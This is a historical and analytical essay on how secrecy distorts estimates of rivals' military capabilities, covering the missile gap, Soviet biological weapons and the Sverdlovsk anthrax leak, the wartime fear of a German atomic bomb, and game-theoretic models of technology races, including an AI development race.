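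US analysts agreed more about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had than about how many it would build. In August 1960, most thought it had about ten. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy expected about 200, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. The estimate included 36 dissenting footnotes. The Soviet Union had 91 launchers in mid-1963. The Air Force believed that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, and its generals made that case to sympathetic senators, including John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson.

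American intelligence could not find the Soviet missiles. U-2 flights had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union, so a lack of photographs proved little. CIA analysts were more puzzled by the lack of other traces, since American experience suggested that a force of 500 missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers. The Air Force had its own list of suspected launch sites, which it gave up only after pressure from other agencies. In April 1960 a joint group finished sorting about 95 possible locations and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the most likely sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and American flights over the Soviet Union stopped.

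In August 1960 an American reconnaissance satellite called CORONA returned its first usable photographs, and in December another mission photographed an ICBM site for the first time. In October 1960 a new type of Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing the commander of the missile forces and many others. American analysts gradually realised that a second generation of Soviet ICBMs was coming. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the West, said that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's programme was still practically non-existent.

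The Soviet Union had decided to build very few of its first ICBMs, which were bulky and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, and to wait for something better. American analysts had assumed that it would deploy the missile widely because it kept testing it. Their figures for mid-1961 fell as that assumption weakened:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961, main estimate | Air Force view |
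|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| **Actual number** | **4** | |

The first three estimates count missiles or launchers expected by mid-1961. The fourth counts launchers believed to be ready in September, except for the Air Force's figure of 50, which is for mid-1961. The September estimate, published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was also the first to forecast the mid-1963 force well, with a range of 75–125. It showed that the Soviet Union did have a large force of medium-range missiles, with 250–300 launchers, most of them within range of Western Europe.

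The main finding appeared in the *Washington Post* within four days. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, officially expressed the new confidence in a speech to business leaders in Virginia. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. Khrushchev was then pressing the West over Berlin, and he learned from the speech that Washington no longer believed his boasts. One explanation for the missiles he sent to Cuba in 1962 is that he wanted to make up for this exposed weakness.

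### Why the build-up continued

The United States kept building missiles after it learned that it was ahead. McNamara had recognised the lead within weeks of taking office in January 1961, but in March Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to make Minuteman ICBMs. These requests led to the large force that McNamara described in his 1967 speech on mutual deterrence.

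McNamara gave his own explanation in the same speech. In 1961 the Soviet Union had few ICBMs but could have built many more. He had no evidence that it planned to, but because American missiles took years to build, he thought it prudent to insure against the possibility. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. The September 1961 estimate fits his account. It lowered the count of existing launchers, but its drafters still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred as soon as practicable and could add 100 or even 150 a year from 1963.

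The competing explanation is domestic politics. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and promised to restore American strength, so he could not easily cut his predecessor's programmes. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* criticises Kennedy less for his Soviet figures, which came from official estimates, than for suggesting that a new government could change the situation. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the episode set patterns in the arms race that outlasted the Cold War.

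The British case of 1909 partly supports the political explanation, because Britain did not cancel the four extra ships after the forecast that had justified them was corrected. Many people at the time suspected the arms industry of encouraging the alarm. David Lloyd George, then chancellor of the exchequer, dismissed the evidence of secret building as "contractors' gossip". In 1912 the *Economist* described regular naval panics as part of the arms trade's business.

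Seligmann's research makes it unlikely that the reports of early contracts were deliberately invented. McKenna had been a determined opponent of military spending and risked his career by asking for eight ships. Naval intelligence still recorded the early contracts as fact in an internal document of 1913, when it had no reason to alarm anyone. The Admiralty also distrusted the best-known industrial informant, H. H. Mulliner, because his firm would profit from new orders. One officer wrote on Mulliner's report that it needed confirmation from "an unprejudiced source".

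The bomber gap is the best evidence that estimates can affect procurement, because photographs helped the White House turn down aircraft the Air Force wanted. Eisenhower trusted the photographs and did not want the bombers. When leaders had already committed to a build-up, as in 1909 and 1961, a lower estimate made much less difference. It seems that frightening estimates made large programmes easier to start, and that politics had more influence over whether they stopped.

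### Why the estimates were too high

Garthoff, himself a former CIA analyst, says that estimators often leaned towards the worst plausible case. They feared that an underestimate could bring defeat, whereas they thought an overestimate would only buy too much insurance. A simple model shows how this habit interacts with secrecy. Suppose that planners must settle on one figure, $F$, for a rival's force, whose true size $X$ they do not know. Each weapon they fail to expect costs them $u$, and each weapon they expect wrongly costs them $o$. They should keep raising the figure until

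$$P(X \le F) = \frac{u}{u+o}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that undercounting a rival's arsenal by one missile is nine times as bad as overcounting it by one. Planners should then choose a figure that has a 90 per cent chance of being high enough. If their best guess is 100 missiles, with a bell-shaped spread of possible values around it and a standard deviation of 20, the right planning figure is about 126. If the rival is more secretive and the standard deviation is 80, the figure rises to about 203, although the best guess has not changed. Secrecy can therefore inflate a careful planner's figure even when the best guess is unbiased.

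A deliberately high estimate of a rival's forces is reasonable as insurance. It becomes misleading when officials present it as a forecast, or when several people each add their own safety margin. In 1909 Admiral Fisher, the British navy's professional head, wanted "a large margin against lying" because Tirpitz had earlier denied ordering ships ahead of schedule. A Foreign Office clerk likewise argued that what mattered was what the Germans could do when the need arose.

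Planning for the worst case can also do harm that the insurance argument leaves out. Garthoff thinks American analysts rarely considered that Soviet plans might depend partly on American ones, so that a build-up against an imagined force might encourage the rival to create a real one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a research group that favours modernising American nuclear forces, rejects the broader claim that American restraint would end arms races, and argues that people who make it know little about how the two superpowers behaved.

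Factory capacity was a poor guide to output in both the German and the Soviet cases. In the ICBM estimate of February 1960, analysts based the low figures on one factory's output and the high figures on two factories' output. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how many factories Soviet leaders meant to use, and they had chosen to make few missiles of that type. Capacity, if measured correctly, sets an upper limit on what a rival can build. The Admiralty measured German capacity incorrectly because it overlooked the late armour plate.

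The armed services also had budgets to protect. The Air Force, which operated the American bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest Soviet missile figures. Parkinson and Potter write that the dissents in the August 1960 estimate supported "the short-term interests of the individual services". The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but they were not necessarily more objective, since they were competing with the Air Force for money and had their own reasons to prefer low figures. Their success shows why it was useful to have agencies with different interests look at the same evidence, especially after the Air Force had to share its list of sites.

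The Soviet Union had another motive to exaggerate its strength, because a weaker state can gain by seeming strong. Khrushchev could hope to win concessions over Berlin by claiming missiles he did not have, as a weak state does when it bluffs in Fearon's model. Soviet secrecy helped by making his claims hard to check. But the bluff also gave American supporters of a build-up their best argument. In 1909, Tirpitz wanted Britain to believe that Germany's naval programme was on schedule, not to overestimate it, but his protests only made British officials more suspicious.

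### When secrecy led to underestimates

Secrecy can lead a state to underestimate a rival's forces as well as overestimate them. Garthoff's list of American mistakes in the 1950s includes both kinds of error. Analysts expected too many Soviet submarines, fighter aircraft and aircraft carriers, but they underestimated the army in the early 1950s, military spending in the middle of the decade, and the number of medium bombers from 1954 to 1957. While the CIA was cutting its estimate of heavy bombers in May 1957, it saw that the Soviet Union was still building medium bombers quickly and might soon have many more than the 700 the agency had forecast. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies admitted that the Soviet Union wanted more medium-range missiles than they had supposed. American analysts had worried most about weapons that could reach America, and had partly overlooked Soviet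 investment in weapons for use against neighbouring countries.

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) made the best-known challenge to the idea that the United States constantly exaggerated Soviet forces. He examined two defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress and found 51 predictions about Soviet missiles and bombers whose deployment had not yet visibly begun. He chose such predictions because they matter most to decisions about what to build, since it is too late to plan a reply once a rival's missile is visible in its silo. The predictions were regularly too low, and Wohlstetter remarked that the belief in American overestimates had spread during the same years.

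The distinction also explains how satellites could improve intelligence without preventing the error. A later American estimate, published by the State Department, forecast 205–235 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1964 and 250–350 for mid-1965. Garthoff gives the actual number in 1963–65 as 209, so the first forecast was good and the second somewhat high. But in March 1963 the agencies had seen no sign that Moscow was trying even to match American numbers (State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, 1963). The Soviet Union began a large build-up later in the decade, and in 1971 it reached 1,450 ICBMs, the number the Air Force had once predicted for mid-1966.

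Part of this was probably uncertainty that the Soviets shared. According to the September 1961 estimate, there was a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet decided how many missiles they wanted in the longer run. If so, even a spy in the Kremlin could not have learned the number. Wohlstetter's evidence refutes the claim that governments always exaggerate hidden forces, but it does not show that better spying would have produced the right number.

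By the mid-1970s the fear of underestimating Soviet forces had returned to Washington. A board of outside advisers on intelligence told President Ford in 1975 that the official estimates had understated Soviet progress, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused the board's request for a competing assessment. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the request in 1976, when Ford was facing a challenge from the right of his party. The Los Angeles Times (1993) called the decision a concession to that wing. Three groups of outsiders received the CIA's secret evidence. One studied Soviet air defences, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet strategic aims. The name "Team B" usually refers to the third group, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

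Team B argued that CIA analysts missed the larger Soviet plan because they looked at each weapon in isolation. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still considers this a fair criticism of American intelligence. But Team B sometimes treated a lack of evidence as a sign of a threat. It noted that the United States had found no Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one unseen. In 1960, the Air Force had made much the same argument about Soviet ICBMs that the United States had not found. Debs and Monteiro's model allows for a hidden programme in such a case, but a government still has to judge how likely it is, and Team B's argument offered no way to lower that estimate.

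Later evidence went against Team B's assessment of Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union had greatly increased the number of warheads on its ICBMs in the 1970s, and many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a surprise attack could destroy most American missiles in their silos. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles could do, and that the window never existed. The United States could count Soviet silos by satellite, but it could not tell from photographs of them how accurate the missiles were. According to an encyclopaedia article on *Team B*, Bush himself came to think that the exercise had begun a process that "lends itself to manipulation".

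## Secret weapons programmes and the choice to reveal them

Khrushchev tried to gain from missiles he did not have. A government with a real but secret weapon has the problem Japan had in 1904: it can deter an attack or win concessions only by revealing an advantage that its rival may then counter. *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, by the political scientists Green and Long (2017), introduces the problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will end life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The machine fails to deter a rogue American general from ordering an attack because Soviet leaders have not yet announced it.

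### When a state gains by revealing a weapon

The Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies defines clandestine capabilities as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. Examples include a method of tracking submarines and a way into a rival's communications. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a long peacetime rivalry can give states a reason to reveal these capabilities, although most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to do so. They expect a state to reveal a capability more readily when it could get the same advantage in another way, and when it doubts that its rival could find a countermeasure.

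A simple formula shows why these conditions matter. Suppose a capability would be worth $W$ in a war, and the probability of war is $q$. Revealing it brings a political gain $D$, but the rival then finds a countermeasure with probability $c$. The owner can replace a share $r$ of whatever it loses. Revealing pays when

$$D > q\,c\,(1-r)\,W.$$

With $W = 100$, $c = 0.8$ and no replacement, the expected loss is 40 if the chance of war is 50%, but only 4 if it is 5%. If the owner can replace half of what it loses, the loss falls further to 2. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the possibility that revealing a weapon makes war less likely. Still, the example suggests why a state might reveal a weapon during a long peace but keep it hidden when war is close.

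Two American programmes of the 1980s illustrate the conditions. In 1986 the US Navy published a strategy that included hunting Soviet missile submarines early in a conventional war. The Soviet Union could respond by building quieter submarines, but that took years, and the navy had several ways of finding them. Over the same period the United States kept secret a project called Canopy Wing, which aimed to disrupt the Soviet high command's communications. Soviet engineers could probably have closed such gaps much faster once they knew of them. (An American soldier, James Hall, sold documents about the project to East Germany.)

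A state can also reveal that it has a capability without revealing how it works. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among its cases. The Pentagon announced in 1980 that it could build aircraft that radar would struggle to detect, but it did not acknowledge the F-117 until 1988, five years after the aircraft entered service. Soviet planners therefore knew that their air defences were vulnerable while they still had little information to help them fix the problem.

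Rivals may copy what a state reveals as well as counter it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this risk in *Correspondence*, an exchange over Green and Long's theory. In the 1970s the United States declassified many documents from its abandoned biological weapons programme. A Soviet bomblet for spreading germs closely resembled one of the American designs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas.

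### A programme that grew under a ban

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, banned such weapons. A British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At the end of 1971, while preparing to sign, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The Soviet Union violated the treaty from the day it came into force in 1975.

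The programme had existed since about 1928. After the expansion it included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which was supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, lists 15 pathogens that this second phase of the programme turned into weapons, including smallpox, plague, anthrax, the Marburg virus and four diseases of livestock. Smithson (2013) puts the stockpile at hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons each of plague and smallpox, but in its official 1992 declaration Russia denied that the Soviet Union had ever amassed such weapons.

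The Soviet biological weapons programme was more secret than the nuclear one because nuclear weapons were legal. Soviet leaders had been less careful in 1938, when Marshal Voroshilov, who ran the armed forces, said in public that the country was "fully prepared" to use gas and bacteria against any enemy that used them first. This was a deterrent threat, but the Kremlin considered it a gross indiscretion. After the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, making a similar threat would also have meant admitting to a treaty violation.

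Green and Long's second condition favoured secrecy too, because a rival that knew of these weapons could have prepared for them. An effective smallpox vaccine existed, and ordinary antibiotics worked against natural plague. Soviet scientists tried to produce antibiotic-resistant strains of plague, though these would have been most useful against a country that did not expect them. Zilinskas thinks that the General Staff wanted to surprise the United States in a nuclear war by spreading disease among the survivors. Keeping the weapons secret to preserve surprise meant that they could not deter anyone in the meantime.

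### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Ken Alibek, a former senior official of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. Estimates of the death toll run as high as 300, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the leak as an example of the accidents that races for dangerous technology can cause, but misdate it to April 1982 and put the deaths at over 100.

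Reports of the outbreak reached the Western press in early 1980, and the United States asked whether Moscow had broken the treaty. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In March an article by the state news agency TASS, "A Germ of Lying", accused Washington of using the story to spur on the arms race, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

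The story about meat was clever because anthrax was common in the region and livestock had died of it that April. In 1988 two Soviet doctors travelled to the United States and presented details of 96 cases, 79 of them supposedly intestinal. Several of the American scientists who later investigated the outbreak found the doctors' case plausible but thought it needed more evidence. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records.

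Meselson and colleagues went to the city in 1992 and 1993 and reconstructed the outbreak without those records. They interviewed families, read gravestones, and used pathologists' notes and a list the Russian government had drawn up to compensate relatives. They mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended classes for army reservists at a base inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. That Monday was the only day between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness when the wind blew along the strip. Animals had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

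This evidence is very strong on where the anthrax came from, but it does not show what Compound 19 was making. Officers there said they had been developing a vaccine. Meselson and colleagues left open what work had caused the release, but they estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped. Satellites that could count missile silos could not have detected this leak or told a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory.

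### What the defectors disclosed

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. His institute officially worked on vaccines and crop protection, but he had orders to develop equipment and production methods for weapons, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). One of the institute's tasks was to prepare a deadlier strain of plague for production. Pasechnik revealed that the Soviet biological weapons effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

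Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, defected in 1992. The two men revealed that the Soviet military had developed virulent strains of smallpox and mass-produced the virus as a weapon, according to Chas (2022). However, both worked on the civilian side of the programme, where even managers were not cleared to know the war plans. Some claims about the programme have also proved wrong. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union never completed or tested a version of its SS-18 intercontinental missile that could deliver germs.

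### Whether Soviet officials believed that America was cheating

In briefings, the KGB had told all the former Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some considered the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited weapons laboratories that the US government was converting to cancer research, and complained of the "superficiality" of the visit.

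American publications may have increased the suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article on pathogens that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the state approved of the idea, so Soviet officers may well have read it as a sign of US policy. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote that the United States had long been working on "genetic weapons", and cited Pentagon budget documents from 1963 and 1970.

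American intelligence had also been lying to Moscow. From 1959 the FBI and the army used a sergeant named Cassidy as a double agent to make the American chemical weapons programme look larger than it was, according to Lobster's *Cold War Stories*. American intelligence also passed false information through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the United States. After Nixon's announcement, it falsely claimed that a hidden American biological programme continued. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether the deceivers had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held.

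Historians cannot say how much difference the false stories made. The stories reached Moscow at about the time Soviet leaders were deciding whether to expand their programme, so they could have influenced the decision. But none of the Politburo papers now available mentions them, and no former Soviet insider has recalled hearing of them. Zilinskas adds that the heads of Soviet intelligence saw raw reports and must have known that the American programme had ended, though they may not have told anyone else. Soviet military intelligence often gave the General Staff exaggerated figures on American forces, and generals then used these figures to win money from the Politburo.

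The programme's supporters had their own reasons for wanting it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. The best argument available to either man was that the United States had a secret programme, and officers without independent information could hardly refute it.

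It seems likely that many people lower down believed there was an American programme, while some at the top knew better and found the belief useful. The American deception was probably a minor cause of the expansion, since the Soviet programme was four decades old and had powerful supporters. But the deception made it harder for any Soviet official to argue that the Americans had really stopped.

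The purpose of the weapons is also disputed. Smithson thinks they were meant mainly for American and other Western targets away from the battlefield. A significant proportion of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named China instead. The two historians could not settle the question, and the military archives remain closed.

### Hidden weapons and imagined ones

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme was the largest in history, but it did not serve as a deterrent because rivals did not know what the Soviet Union had. It also did not provoke a biological arms race with the United States. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value", and the United States did not restart its own programme. Yet the American programme, which had already closed, helped Soviet officials justify theirs. A state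 may therefore not react to a weapon its rival has hidden, and may join an arms race because it wrongly believes its rival has one.

Suspicion can sometimes also deter. According to Zilinskas, Soviet deception led senior American officials to believe that Moscow was far ahead in chemical weapons. Harold Brown, defence secretary from 1977 to 1981, expected the Soviet Union to use them in a war even if NATO did not. Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet general, later called them a secondary weapon that his side would have used only in retaliation. China has kept the size of its nuclear force vague for decades without losing the ability to deter, but it has never hidden that the force exists. The Soviet Union could not hint that it had biological weapons without casting doubt on its commitment to the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had signed.

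### The disclosure dilemma

A state that discovers a rival's secret programme has to decide whether to tell others. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that governments often want to expose violations of international rules but fear revealing how they found out. A published satellite photograph shows what the satellite can detect, and a detail known to only a few officials may identify a spy. The CIA faced this problem in the 1950s, when it released its lower bomber estimates without mentioning the U-2.

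An international organisation can help if it can use secret intelligence without passing it on. Carnegie and Carson found that after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But states that supply the intelligence gain quiet influence over an organisation that is supposed to be open.

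Exposure can also weaken the rule it is meant to defend. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2014) that other states learn from publicity both that cheating is more common than they thought and that a particular rival has become more dangerous. Either discovery may tempt them to cheat too. Carnegie and Carson examined 13 secret nuclear programmes that American intelligence had detected. They conclude that a government enforcing a rule should keep quiet only if publicity will not make the violator stop and other states are likely to respond with violations of their own. Otherwise, it should publish what it knows. This advice is hard to follow because the government must predict how the violator and other states will react before it decides whether to publish.

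Britain and the United States chose to keep quiet about Pasechnik. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectorate that could receive his evidence in confidence, and they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, the reforming Soviet leader. They protested privately in May 1990. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders debated how to maintain the cover-up and rebuffed the protests. When Alibek brought the official denial to the foreign ministry, a deputy minister said he knew none of it was true. The British press did not name Pasechnik until 1994, according to Zilinskas.

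Private pressure led to some visits to Soviet sites in 1991, and in 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the treaty. That September Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military biological institutes, but it never let them in. After Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999, Russia again claimed that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

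## Not knowing how far a rival has got in a technology race

Rivals in a technology race usually hide how far they have got. Soviet officials defended their biological weapons programme by pointing to an American one that had already closed. Thirty years earlier, American scientists had raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had already given up on building one. In theoretical models, knowing more about a rival's progress can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

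### The fear of a German bomb

German scientists discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms can split and release energy. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that this could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that German research had begun. The warning had little effect at first. According to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, the first government grant was $6,000, and the government had spent only about $300,000 by November 1941.

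American fears peaked in mid-1942, when scientists were convinced a bomb was feasible. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs would be ready. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on the German project. He assumed that German scientists were as good as American ones and might have started earlier. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped his case for speeding up his own work.

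Other scientists had scraps of evidence. A German physicist had published an article on nuclear energy in 1939. Peter Debye, a Dutch physicist forced out of his institute in Berlin, had seen almost every German expert on the subject going in and out of the institute. A second-hand report from Switzerland claimed that Germany had already achieved a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. From such evidence, American scientists made estimates of the German lead that ranged from six months to three years.

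The report of a chain reaction was false. That same month, June 1942, German scientists decided that separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs was too difficult in wartime, and turned to reactors for ships. The head of the German project later put its total cost at about 5 million marks, compared with 200 or 300 million for rockets. Wellerstein writes that the Germans knew about the same possibilities as the Americans but judged the work harder and riskier, and thought anyone else was very unlikely to succeed. American experts had inferred that Germany had a large programme from its ability to run one, as they did with Soviet missiles in the 1950s.

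### What the Alsos mission found

American secrecy made the mistake harder to correct. According to the Nuclear Museum, military intelligence officers could not judge German progress because the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, was too secret for them to be told about atomic energy. In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, took charge of atomic intelligence himself.

By the end of that year the British had concluded that the German work was making no progress. They had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily track Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of large enough factories. Groves replied in January 1944 that this evidence was "indirect and negative". He considered even a small chance of a German bomb unacceptable, and would not rely on the evidence while reports persisted that Germany had enough raw material.

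The Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies across Europe to look for better evidence. In Paris in August 1944, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie told them that the Germans had made little progress, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, thought he knew nothing about what was happening in Germany. In Brussels the team learned that a Belgian firm had shipped more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium to Germany since 1940. The shipments were alarming but did not prove that anyone was building a bomb.

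The decisive evidence came from Strasbourg in November, where the team found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg. They showed that Germany had not begun to separate uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and had never achieved a chain reaction. According to HistoryNet, Goudsmit thought the Germans were about where the United States had been in 1940. A passage by Rick Atkinson in The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023) adds that German scientists had needed a "certificate of urgency" to buy two slide rules. The Strasbourg papers were unusually good evidence because they were not written for foreign readers, but the Allies had to capture a city to get them. Even then, Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German scientists and their materials.

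German physicists were just as wrong about the Americans. Goudsmit told a Senate hearing that leading German physicists had thought atomic weapons "a hundred years away" and believed the Allies were even further from success, according to TIME. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how some of them, by then prisoners in England, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. The main purpose of the Manhattan Project's secrecy was to hide it from Germany. That secrecy may well have made the race less intense, since a German government that knew of the project would have had a strong reason to restart its own.

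### Why the Americans carried on

Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, later gave two reasons for building the bomb: Germany must not get it first, and if the United States did, it would have "a great new instrument for shortening the war". The Strasbourg papers removed only the first reason. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) wrote that he never heard any responsible member of the government suggest that the weapon should not be used.

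Officials had considered targets other than Germany well before Strasbourg. In May 1943 a committee overseeing the project favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. According to Groves's summary, quoted by Makhijani, one reason was that the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. The physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though he published this memory 40 years later.

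Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He had already begun to doubt that his work was justified, but had stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut, according to an interview published by the National Security Archive. Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that the colleagues who shared his concerns stayed mostly out of scientific curiosity, while others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan or feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. The programme began out of fear of Germany, but by 1944 it no longer needed that fear to continue.

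The project is also a standard example of a race that tempts states to take risks. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues showed that this was very improbable, but some worry remained until the first test, on 16 July 1945. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) attributes the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb. That fear may explain the earlier haste, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

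### When knowing more adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race between teams to develop the first powerful AI. The model also applies to other technologies where finishing first matters a great deal. Each team has a capability $x$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is $x - s$, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At the maximum of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

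Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and both capabilities are public. The weaker team could drop all its precautions, so the leader can't set its safety level higher than its lead without risking losing the race. If it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses $s = 0.3$, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If each team knows only its own capability, a stronger team takes more care because it expects to be ahead. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety level.

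The results depend on how widely capabilities vary. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum. Solving the model for two teams with enmity 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
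| **4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Public knowledge is riskier in the lower rows because the conditions for danger are easier to meet. When capabilities are private, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, so both teams must be weak. When capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks if the teams are close in capability, however strong they are.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the result can reverse when enmity is low. When enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge. They also found that extra competitors usually increase the danger, but can make a weak competitor less likely to win when capabilities are private and vary widely.

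### How decisiveness changes the result

In that model, the smallest advantage in performance guarantees victory. Real research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind may still find the answer first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore made winning a matter of probability. Two states have performance $k_i = x_i - s_i$, and state 1 wins with probability

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}.$$

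The number $m$ is decisiveness. When $m = 1$, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning. When $m = 10$, it gives 88%. As $m$ grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. If $\eta$ is enmity, state 1's expected payoff is

$$u_1 = s_1P_1 + (1-\eta)\,s_2P_2.$$

The first term is the value of winning without a disaster, and the second is the value of the rival doing so.

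Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three cases:

- **Unknown.** Neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, which is shared uncertainty.
- **Private.** Each state knows only its own capability.
- **Public.** Both states know both capabilities.

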